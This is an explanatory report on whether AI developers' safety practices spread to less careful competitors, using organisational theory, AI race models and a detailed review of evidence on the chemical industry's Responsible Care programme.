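# Whether safety practices spread from careful AI developers to less careful ones

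## How a safety practice can pass from one company to another

In the study of organisations, diffusion is the spread of a practice from the companies that started it to others. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers differ in how much they do about safety. Some test their models for severe risks before release, publish the rules they follow and restrict access to models they cannot yet secure. Others do less of this, or do it later. "Careful" and "less careful" describe conduct that outsiders can observe, such as testing, safeguards, security and disclosure, not motives.

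If one less careful developer can cause severe harm, the most careful developer's conduct does not determine the overall risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem with two rival companies, in which the danger depends on the capability of whichever company is ahead. Once that capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both companies face the same disaster, and a company that slows down while behind does not reduce the danger. So it matters whether careful practices spread to other companies and still work there.

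The companies at issue are mainly the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stand out as of December 2026, and *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) calls the frontier a race among those three. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also counted xAI and Meta among the leaders in capability. xAI has since merged with the rocket company SpaceX, but TMTPost's Chinese-language survey *四位掌权者，四种命运* (August 2026) still places it among four American AI giants.

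### Four outcomes

A developer might test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and hold back any model that scores above a set level. A company that does not yet follow this rule can respond in four ways. In real adoption, it runs the tests and acts on the results. In paper adoption, it publishes or signs the rule but carries on as before. In no adoption, it does nothing. In hollowing out, which takes longer, it keeps the rule's name but gradually raises the set level or makes the delay optional. A laggard, meaning a company whose safety performance is clearly below that of its peers, can hollow out a rule, and so can the company that wrote it.

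Sociologists call it "decoupling" when an organisation adopts a practice only on paper. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, trace the idea to the 1970s. An organisation faces outside expectations that conflict with running its business efficiently, so it adopts the structure outsiders want to see and leaves its daily work unchanged. This succeeds only while outsiders take the organisation at its word, so it has a reason to avoid close inspection. In AI, holding back a finished model is expensive, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply superficially.

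These outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside the company. A developer's frontier safety policy is a public document that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but few people can watch the developer carry it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that outsiders can overestimate or underestimate a company's safety practices, since a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal controls than one with many.

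Even when a company really follows a safety practice, its product may not become safer. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on decoupling, distinguishes failing to carry out a policy from carrying it out without achieving its purpose. In the second case, a company may run every required test and learn nothing useful because the tests do not measure the danger. Better compliance would not fix this problem, which the review argues has become the more common of the two.

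### How practices spread

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives the standard account of why organisations in the same field grow alike. Organisations give way to whoever has power over them (coercive pressure), copy others when they are unsure what to do (mimetic pressure), and follow what their professions consider proper (normative pressure).

A company is most likely to copy a safety practice easily when the practice benefits the company itself. Every developer wants a test that catches faults before customers do, for example. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental code, King and Lenox note that an industry programme can speed up this kind of learning by bringing companies together to compare what works. But many safety practices don't benefit the company that adopts them, because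 it bears the cost and the delay while the public gets most of the benefit. The argument doesn't hold for those practices.

When companies are uncertain, they copy more widely. They imitate competitors that seem successful or prestigious, whether or not the practice contributed to that success. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells an example from DiMaggio and Powell's research. WNET, a public television station in New York, faced deep budget cuts and hired consultants. They proposed a more top-down structure that would make the station seem modern, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster. A company that copies a practice for appearance can easily adopt it formally without following it.

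Practices also spread when people change jobs. Engineers and researchers with similar training tend to share a view of what a competent developer does, and they take that view with them to a new employer. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study by Still and Strang of a bank that chose to imitate the practices of highly prestigious firms and of firms from which it had recruited executives. By the same logic, a developer that hires few people from careful competitors, or gives them little say, will learn less this way.

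Pressure from peers is more deliberate. A trade association can publish the names of members that fall short, and King and Lenox observe that even a closed meeting of chief executives can embarrass the one with the worst record. The other available punishments are weak. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that US antitrust law forbids companies to boycott a competitor together or to raise its costs. Companies can expel a member from their programme, but the member can leave first, and they cannot make an outsider join.

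Customers can press a company to adopt a safety practice by refusing to buy from it otherwise. Some require a certificate from an outside auditor before they will accept a supplier. Investors can favour companies that adopt a standard, and insurers can charge them less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes how such demands change an AI laboratory's incentives. If only one laboratory lets hostile outsiders try to refute its safety claims, it loses time to its competitors. Once large buyers write this requirement into their purchasing rules, complying helps a laboratory win business.

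This route depends on how well customers can judge an AI system's safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that buyers could judge it well. The systems are complex, and even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. A buyer who cannot tell a safe system from a risky one will not pay more for the safe one. Buyers also have little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers.

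Law can reach companies that do not respond to any of these pressures. Even the prospect of a law can have an effect, since, as Lenox argues, companies often regulate themselves in the hope of forestalling legislation. Careful companies may also ask the government to make their own standard compulsory. This would bind companies that have not adopted the standard, but it can also protect established companies against cheaper rivals, which is why some antitrust specialists distrust it. A milder option is for the state to reward members of a programme with easier permits or preference in public contracts. Lenox would allow such rewards only if the programme can already keep out members that do not do what it requires.

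### What holds a practice back

Outsiders who know little about individual companies tend to judge the industry as a whole. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* compares this shared reputation to a common fishing ground that any one user can spoil. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the US nuclear operators' safety institute said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Stock prices show the effect. Barnett and King cite a study in which one pharmaceutical company's drug recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. In the same study, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' stock fell more than the stock of the company that made the faulty cars.

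A shared reputation gives careful companies a reason to help the others improve. But companies that do nothing also benefit from the industry's good name, because nobody can exclude them from it. This is called free riding. According to Lenox, programmes survive it when a few large companies have so much to lose from a scandal that they will maintain the industry's reputation even while others do little.

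One remedy is to give members a badge, so that only they get the credit. But a badge is very valuable to a company with something to hide, because it reassures people who cannot check for themselves. It may also help in court, where following the industry's usual practice counts as evidence of reasonable care. A programme that cannot screen its members therefore tends to attract such companies, a problem known as adverse selection. Once inside, they can shirk. King and Lenox write of a "smoke screen", in which companies that would have revealed something about themselves by responding differently to public pressure now all look the same.

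Careful companies may respond by staying out of a programme. Lenox calls companies that do the work without joining "loners", and suggests that some stay out because the other members would harm their reputation. Absence from a programme is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Lenox also warns that if members cut back together, they gradually lower the industry's standard of reasonable care, because usual practice defines that standard.

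Competitive pressure affects even companies that would like to comply. Askell and colleagues write that safety can require a developer to spend money and time, give up some performance, and decide against selling some products. The most serious loss may be the developer's lead over its competitors. How serious depends on the value of being first, which they concede may be small, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research without paying for it.

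Theorists disagree about whether fear of a common disaster would restrain such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not, however large the disaster. If a company expects its rival to press on, it faces the catastrophe whether or not it waits, so its choice depends only on the advantage of moving first. Fudenberg and Koh reach a less pessimistic result, seemingly in large part because holding back achieves more in their model. The leader can pause at any time, and the risk falls as safety research catches up.

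Their model also gives a rough idea of when two evenly matched companies do better by keeping to the pace of safety research than by racing. Racing makes their profits grow faster, but restraint is worth more to both once the risk of disaster, expressed as a constant yearly rate, exceeds the extra growth. In an invented example where profits grow by 10% a year with racing and 5% at the safe pace, that happens when the risk exceeds 5% a year. Even then, the companies may race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Secrecy makes restraint less likely, because a company that can hide new capabilities until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

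In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simpler race with human players. Their analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. The unsafe choice also brought a larger immediate reward, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%.

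Players chose unsafe development more often after a rival had done so, and were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival made a safe move. Falling behind also appeared to encourage risk, although that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). These were exploratory findings about individuals in a game where the risk fell only on the person who took it. They make competitive pressure plausible, but provide little evidence of how strong it is in a company.

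### A worked example

Suppose that a safety programme gives its members benefits that outsiders do not get, such as customers' trust and some legal protection, and that these are worth 10 to a company. Compliance costs a careful company 4, because it already does most of what the rules require, and costs a laggard 15. The careful company would therefore gain 6 by joining and complying, while the laggard would lose 5.

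Without checks, the laggard joins the programme and shirks, gaining 10. On these figures, the careful company would also make more money by shirking. It may comply anyway because it has more to lose if the programme fails, and an expected penalty above 4 for shirking would make complying more profitable.

The expected penalty is the loss from being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a loss of 24 with a 50% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 12. Membership is worth 10 to the laggard. Once the expected penalty exceeds 10, joining and shirking would leave the laggard worse off than not joining, so it stays out. Expulsion alone cannot keep it out, because expulsion takes away at most the 10 that membership was worth. It has to come with a further loss, such as public disgrace. The programme then has fewer shirkers, but the practice has not spread, because the laggard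 goes on as before.

The laggard joins the programme and complies only if the expected penalty for not complying exceeds 15 and staying out costs it more than 5. Customers can make staying out costly by refusing to buy from companies outside the programme, and governments can do so by fining those companies.

| Expected penalty for shirking | Cost of staying out | Join and comply | Join and shirk | Stay out | The laggard's best choice |
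|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 10 | 0 | Join and shirk |
| 12 | 0 | −5 | −2 | 0 | Stay out |
| 16 | 0 | −5 | −6 | 0 | Stay out |
| 12 | 6 | −5 | −2 | −6 | Join and shirk |
| 16 | 6 | −5 | −6 | −6 | Join and comply |

When customers insist on membership, a laggard may join and shirk even if the audits were strong enough to keep it out before. This happens when it loses 12 by shirking and 6 by staying out. Because membership is worth 10, its net loss from joining and shirking is only 2, compared with 5 from joining and complying. Pressure to join therefore has to come with checks strong enough to make complying the better choice, or companies will again adopt the practice only on paper.

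## Responsible Care: who joined the chemical industry's programme and what changed

For more than a decade, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was much like the unchecked one in that example. Members of the industry's main trade association had to join, but no outsider had to verify what they did under it. From 1987, the US government collected figures on the toxic emissions of individual plants, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they can seldom do for a voluntary programme.

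### Bhopal and the industry's reputation

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King put the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, and other estimates are higher. The next year, the same company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, also had a leak, which made it harder to believe that such accidents could happen only abroad.

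Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40% to 58%. In polls that King and Lenox cite, people said the industry had no self-control and did not put safety first.

Individual companies could do little about this. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured how people's opinions of it varied with their distance from its plants, as von Knebel recounts in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry. Dow's president, David Buzzelli, concluded that running its own plants well hardly affected the company's image.

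Responsible Care began in Canada, where the chemical trade association made it compulsory for members after Bhopal. The US association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), followed in October 1989. More than 200 industry experts helped write the codes. Large companies such as Dow and Union Carbide led the effort and arranged to share knowledge so that smaller companies could comply more cheaply. Spreading good practice was part of the plan from the start, since one of the programme's principles committed members to helping others who make, use or transport chemicals.

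The association also aimed to avoid costly government regulation, which Lenox notes was one of its stated reasons for creating the programme. Some insurance brokers offered discounts of up to 30% on cover for environmental damage, depending on how far a company had put the codes into practice. The association test-marketed every part of the publicity campaign before launching it in 1990. According to von Knebel, the campaign stressed a commitment to improve because polls and focus groups had identified this as the industry's strongest message.

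### What members had to do

The programme consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The principles were broad commitments, such as reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public, and giving safety priority when planning new products. The codes covered community relations and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (avoiding fires, explosions and leaks), employees' health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", which extended a company's responsibility to its suppliers and customers.

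These codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste and emissions. It ranked prevention at the source above recycling, and recycling above treatment, but set no target for the size of the reductions. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

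Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The association let them move at their own pace as long as they reported some progress. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the rules, but it had expelled nobody for this when King and Lenox published their study in 2000.

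The association later made outside certification compulsory, starting in 2005 according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The studies of emissions and accidents below cover no years after 2001, so they describe the programme before that rule.

### Who joined

King and Lenox took their emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the government's record of toxic emissions by facility. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

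King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Each chemical's weight is one divided by the government's threshold for reporting an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. A facility's total is the sum of its emissions of 246 chemicals, each multiplied by that chemical's toxicity weight.

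Big plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. For each narrow sector and year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's relative emissions are the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate. A company's score is the average of its plants' relative emissions, with larger plants counting for more.

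Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, specialised in chemicals or had a well-known name, as measured by whether business students recognised the company or its brands. This is consistent with companies joining to protect a shared reputation, since these companies had the most to lose. But members also tended to have higher emissions than others of their size and sector, and to work in dirtier sectors.

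The higher relative emissions of members in 1990 are weaker evidence than they first appear that the programme suffered from adverse selection, with the dirtiest companies joining to hide their records. The association imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, many of which had joined for other reasons. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They also had higher relative emissions than companies that stayed out, but the relationship was only about half as strong. Companies that left the programme were also dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

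Members may also have looked dirtier than they were. If they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, their recorded totals would be higher. The study also measured a plant's size by its workforce, so a plant that produced a lot with few workers would seem to pollute more for its size than it did.

### Whether members polluted less

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period that King and Lenox studied, so members could truthfully report large reductions whether or not the programme had achieved anything. The same problem affects the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026), which reports a 24% reduction since 2017 in the most serious class of process accidents, based on members' data alone. Measuring a programme's effect requires estimating what its members would have done without it.

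King and Lenox compared how much companies' relative emissions improved from year to year after 1990. In the raw figures, members and non-members improved at almost the same rate. But members had started out dirtier, and dirtier companies generally improved faster. After King and Lenox allowed for this, and for size, sector and other characteristics, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement.

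A lasting difference between plants could produce this result even if the programme did no harm. For example, members' plants might look dirty every year because they employ few people for the amount they make. The model predicts that a dirty plant will improve, as plants often do after an unusually bad year. But plants that look dirty because of low staffing would keep looking dirty, so members would seem to be making poor progress.

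King and Lenox therefore also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company or plant with itself at different times. In this model, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left the programme between 1990 and 1996, and the model can detect its effect only from those that did, so the estimates are imprecise. For companies, a rough 95% range runs from −0.15 to 0.01, on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.40. For individual plants, it runs from −0.05 to 0.03. These results don't establish that the programme slowed its members down, but they make a large benefit unlikely.

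Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for self-selection in a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, because companies that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling to clean up and want help, and better than it is if they join because they were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also doubted some of the data behind the earlier study. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in some years from a production figure that companies reported inconsistently, so that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

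To solve this, the researchers looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. In their example, Dow might come under pressure from local regulators or politicians to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow would have to make those reductions anyway, so joining Responsible Care would cost it less. Membership would apply to all its plants, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes when such pressure makes Dow more likely to be a member, the researchers can attribute the change to the programme.

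This only works for companies with several plants. For the whole sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors of membership, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began and how many plants in the same branch of the industry were taking part.

The final estimate, published in 2013, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. It used data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership also raised pollution intensity, which accounts for a plant's size, by 15.1%. The average plant in the sample was reducing its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset about four years of average reductions.

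This figure is reliable only to the extent that the reasons for joining had no other effect on pollution. Dow, for example, might have learned something in New Jersey that it then used in Louisiana. The method would wrongly attribute that improvement to Responsible Care, so this flaw cannot explain an unfavourable result. Earlier membership of the association is a more doubtful predictor. Long-standing members may have differed from other companies in lasting ways, such as making products that are harder to clean up, and the method could then wrongly attribute the resulting difference in pollution to the programme. The researchers controlled for past pollution, size and sector, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

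Members might pollute more if they used the programme to hide that they were making less effort to control pollution, but neither study observed companies doing this. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that Responsible Care reduced its members' emissions, though it is less certain that the programme increased them.

### What members gained

If the companies wanted to repair the industry's reputation, they seem to have succeeded. Barnett and King studied 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone. To find out whether an accident at one company hurt the others, they followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. They compared each company's share price over the five days after an accident with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market.

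Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after 1989. For comparison, shares of the company that had the accident fell by about 1.4%.

Barnett and King tested whether investors had stopped thinking about Bhopal by including the time since the disaster in their model, and it did not explain the change. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies, which did less harm to the rest of the industry than they had before. This was still true when they allowed for differences between individual years, which suggests that the members had done something to calm investors.

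Barnett and King think better communication explains the change. Members gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials, while the association paid for advertising and helped coordinate the response to accidents. The researchers did not measure how much of this each member did, so their explanation is an inference. When another company had an accident, the programme protected non-members as much as members, so companies could benefit without joining.

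Public anger had been one of the main pressures on the chemical industry. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of a problem instead of the problem itself. The programme's members appear to have regained some public confidence without doing better on emissions than companies outside it. Members that lag on safety then have less reason to improve.

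Membership also affected how the government treated companies. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) examined inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. It focused on planned inspections, the only kind not triggered by a plant's current performance. Members received fewer of these than non-members, and those they did receive may have been more lenient. Their overall chance of an inspection was no lower, since OSHA also inspects plants for other reasons.

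Companies might have joined the programme because they were already getting a lot of attention from inspectors, which would make it hard to tell whether membership itself affected inspections. *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2016), an earlier version of the study, used a statistical model to correct for this and also found fewer planned inspections among members. Membership seems to have brought some relief from inspection even though joining did not require outside proof of good conduct. That relief made membership more valuable to every company, including any that joined without intending to follow the codes.

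### Whether the programme put pressure on non-members

King and Lenox also found that the industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and that non-members accounted for much of the change. This seems to contradict the idea that the programme achieved nothing. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the yearly reduction in emissions increased from 1987–89 to 1990–96 in each of the four versions of their model.

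| Version of the model | Non-members | Members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, standard | 10.8 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Companies, fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 | 10.8 |
| Facilities, standard | 13.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Facilities, fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 | 8.6 |

The difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in every version. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before. Their conclusion fits the company figures better than the facility figures, in which members also seem to have sped up, though by less than non-members.

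They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme would have spread better conduct by exposing non-members to pressure while shielding members from it.

Li and Khanna's results give this some support, since OSHA did make fewer planned visits to members. But OSHA inspects workplaces for dangers to employees, so its visits would not necessarily make a company reduce its toxic emissions. Barnett and King's results are evidence against it. They found no significant difference between how much an accident elsewhere in the industry hurt members' shares and how much it hurt non-members' shares. If outsiders had become more suspicious of non-members in particular, non-members' shares should have fallen further. Share prices reflect what investors expect regulators, customers and campaigners to do, so this is fairly broad evidence, although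 it concerns accidents and not routine pollution.

The finding may also depend on how one measures progress. In the earlier draft of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger calculated plants' average air pollution per worker, again weighted by toxicity. Between 1990 and 2000, it fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among non-members. These are raw averages, and members may have improved faster because they had more room to improve. Still, they make it hard to say with confidence that non-members made more progress.

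King and Lenox also had only three years of data from before the programme, the first three years of the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies may have changed how they estimated their emissions as they got used to the new system, which would affect the comparison. Responsible Care may have put pressure on non-members, but the evidence for this is thin.

### Fewer accidents

After the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that the oil and gas drilling industry adopt a programme modelled on Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, who also wrote the later pollution study, then tested this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They combined emissions data with OSHA's accident records for 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies between 1988 and 2001.

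The researchers counted 304 accidents that companies are legally required to report because they killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members may have had more dangerous plants to begin with, so the researchers again needed a reason for joining that did not itself affect the accident rate.

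This time they used a law on hazardous air pollutants, a group of especially harmful chemicals. Companies that emitted these had to install equipment that burns or absorbs them before they leave the plant, whether or not the companies joined Responsible Care. Joining therefore cost these companies less, and it brought good publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that controlling these pollutants has little to do with preventing accidents, which involves measures such as putting guards on machinery and stopping pressure from building up.

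Using this method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. The effect was larger for a narrower group of accidents, made up of fires, explosions and similar failures, and accidents involving breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes. The table gives their estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

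| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process failures and breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The reductions in all accidents and in the narrower group are statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard. If the programme had no effect, chance could still produce results this strong up to one time in ten. The reduction in fatal accidents is not significant even at the 10% level.

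The estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. The model predicts that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 6.70 accidents of the narrower kind but only 4.31 serious accidents in total, even though the total includes the narrower kind. Even 4.31 is almost four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members' plants may have been more dangerous, but a difference that large would need an explanation. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight.

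A different method, propensity score matching, gave a much smaller effect. It pairs each member's plant with non-members' plants that, judging by their recorded characteristics, were about as likely to be in the programme. It estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 0.66 a year for every 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, so this estimate implies that the programme prevented roughly 30% of the accidents they would otherwise have had. Matching cannot correct for differences that the records do not show, so it would underestimate the benefit if members' plants had hidden dangers, as the other method implies.

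Even the smaller estimate, a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants, implies about seven fewer accidents a year across the 1,037 plants in the sample owned by members. At an average of $26 million in property damage per accident, that would save about $180 million a year. The larger estimate implies savings of about $800 million a year.

Both methods give results in the same direction. This is the best evidence that Responsible Care changed what its members did, though it is weaker than the headline figure of 69.3% suggests.

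### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

The same companies followed both sets of codes, with the same annual reports and no outside checks on either. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results to how much each practice benefited the company. An accident can destroy equipment, lead to lawsuits and raise insurance costs, so preventing one saves the company money. Reducing toxic emissions often brings no such savings, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory.

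Preventing accidents can also cost less than cutting pollution. A company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay more attention to safety, and employees have reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution usually requires capital spending to redesign the production process or treat waste.

On this account, Responsible Care worked mainly by reminding managers about safety. Chief executives had to sign a report on their company's safety record, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading companies could press those who had fallen behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety. Such reminders help when managers have neglected a profitable practice, but they do not change the cost of a practice to the company.

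The explanation fits the results, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did not test it separately. Accidents and pollution also differ in other ways. For example, a death or an explosion is hard to hide, while companies estimate and report their own emissions, so members may have cared more about failures that outsiders would notice.

Another study by the same researchers is relevant, although it is not about Responsible Care. Exposure to toxic chemicals at work often harms people slowly and costs the employer little. In many US states, employees cannot sue over workplace injuries and have to claim compensation through insurance instead. A small company's premiums may hardly rise after a claim, because they depend on the record of similar businesses. If companies act on safety mainly when it pays, voluntary rules should do little to reduce this kind of exposure.

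*Protecting Workers from Adverse Chemical Exposure* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2012) examined exposure measurements from 1,103 chemical plants between 1984 and 2009. OSHA inspectors took the measurements with sampling devices that employees wore, so the results did not depend on companies' own reports. The paper compared two kinds of exposure limits. OSHA sets legal limits, most of which date from 1971, and a scientific association publishes voluntary limits, which it updates regularly and which are often stricter.

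On average, plants reduced exposure by almost as much as the legal limits required, but by only a tenth of what the voluntary limits recommended. The voluntary limits had the most effect at plants with very high exposure, but even there, tightening a limit by 1% reduced exposure by 0.42%.

Knowledge alone may not be enough to help the companies that are furthest behind. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 facilities by Nash and Howard, who found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had an environmental programme. Information also flowed more easily among these companies. The programme's meetings and workshops may therefore have helped companies that were already fairly careful more than they helped the laggards.

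Plants were similarly divided on chemical exposure. At about three-quarters of the plants that OSHA inspected between 2003 and 2009, every test result met the voluntary limits. But at 18.1%, exposure to at least one chemical was above the voluntary limit and still within the legal one. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that making the stricter limits compulsory would reduce exposure at these plants, while most of the others would not have to change anything.

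## Audits and expulsion in industry programmes

Responsible Care's poor record on emissions might be due to its lack of enforcement rather than a weakness in voluntary codes generally. The trade association later changed its rules, which allowed researchers to test the effect of outside checks.

### From self-assessment to certification

At first, only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how much progress each member had made. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association gradually made this arrangement stricter. In 1996, its board told members to have every practice in place by the end of 1999. It also began giving one of its committees the names of companies that were falling behind, so that other members could urge them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000, the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance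 and send them the ranking.

In the mid-1990s, the association also introduced an optional review by managers from other chemical companies. The review team, which had to include someone from the local community, questioned employees, walked around the plant and spoke to neighbours and suppliers. It checked that the company had a system for meeting the codes, but not how well the system worked. For example, it would confirm that the company had a written plan for transport accidents without judging whether the plan was adequate. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

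Li and colleagues describe a simpler check by campaigners. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group phoned 192 Responsible Care plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. The group got responses from 58% of the plants, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. When it repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after the board set its deadline, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

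The association approved compulsory outside certification in 2002. By then, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*), so membership revealed less about a company than it once had. Research may also have influenced the decision. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King writes that the industry at first resisted the critical study he published with Lenox, but then responded constructively.

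From 2005, members had to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditing firm, which visited their headquarters and some of their plants. They had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and had to renew the certificate every three years. They could be audited against the association's own management standard or against a version that also covered ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. As is usual with such certificates, companies chose and paid their own auditors.

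### Whether certification worked

Two studies used a method called difference-in-differences to compare members' plants with other US chemical plants before and after the 2005 rule. If emissions fell by 30% at members' plants and by 25% elsewhere, the estimated effect of certification would be a reduction of five percentage points. This assumes that emissions in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without certification.

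Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied this method to the emissions of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They used the same kind of correction for companies' choice to join as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had used for the programme's early years. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions across models with different assumptions.

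An earlier draft of the study, with a larger sample of 4,169 plants, had seemed more favourable. It estimated that certification reduced air emissions by about 49,000 pounds per plant a year. But members' plants emitted far more to begin with, so they could cut more pounds without making a larger proportional reduction. In the draft's simplest comparison, average emissions fell by about a third at members' plants, from about 150,000 to 100,000 pounds, and by about a quarter at the others, from 64,000 to 48,000.

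A few very large plants can also dominate such averages. When Vidovic and colleagues looked at proportional changes instead, the estimated benefit of certification shrank to about 1%, with a rough 95% range from a 14% reduction to a 14% increase. Their draft therefore rules out a large average benefit but not a moderate one. Weak evidence suggests that members had begun to do better than non-members by 2010, which would make sense if companies needed several years to act on their audits.

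King was more optimistic, writing that the new rules seemed to have had a positive effect. He cited a 2005 article he had written with Lenox and Terlaak, but it appeared in the year certification became compulsory, so it could not have measured the effect of that requirement.

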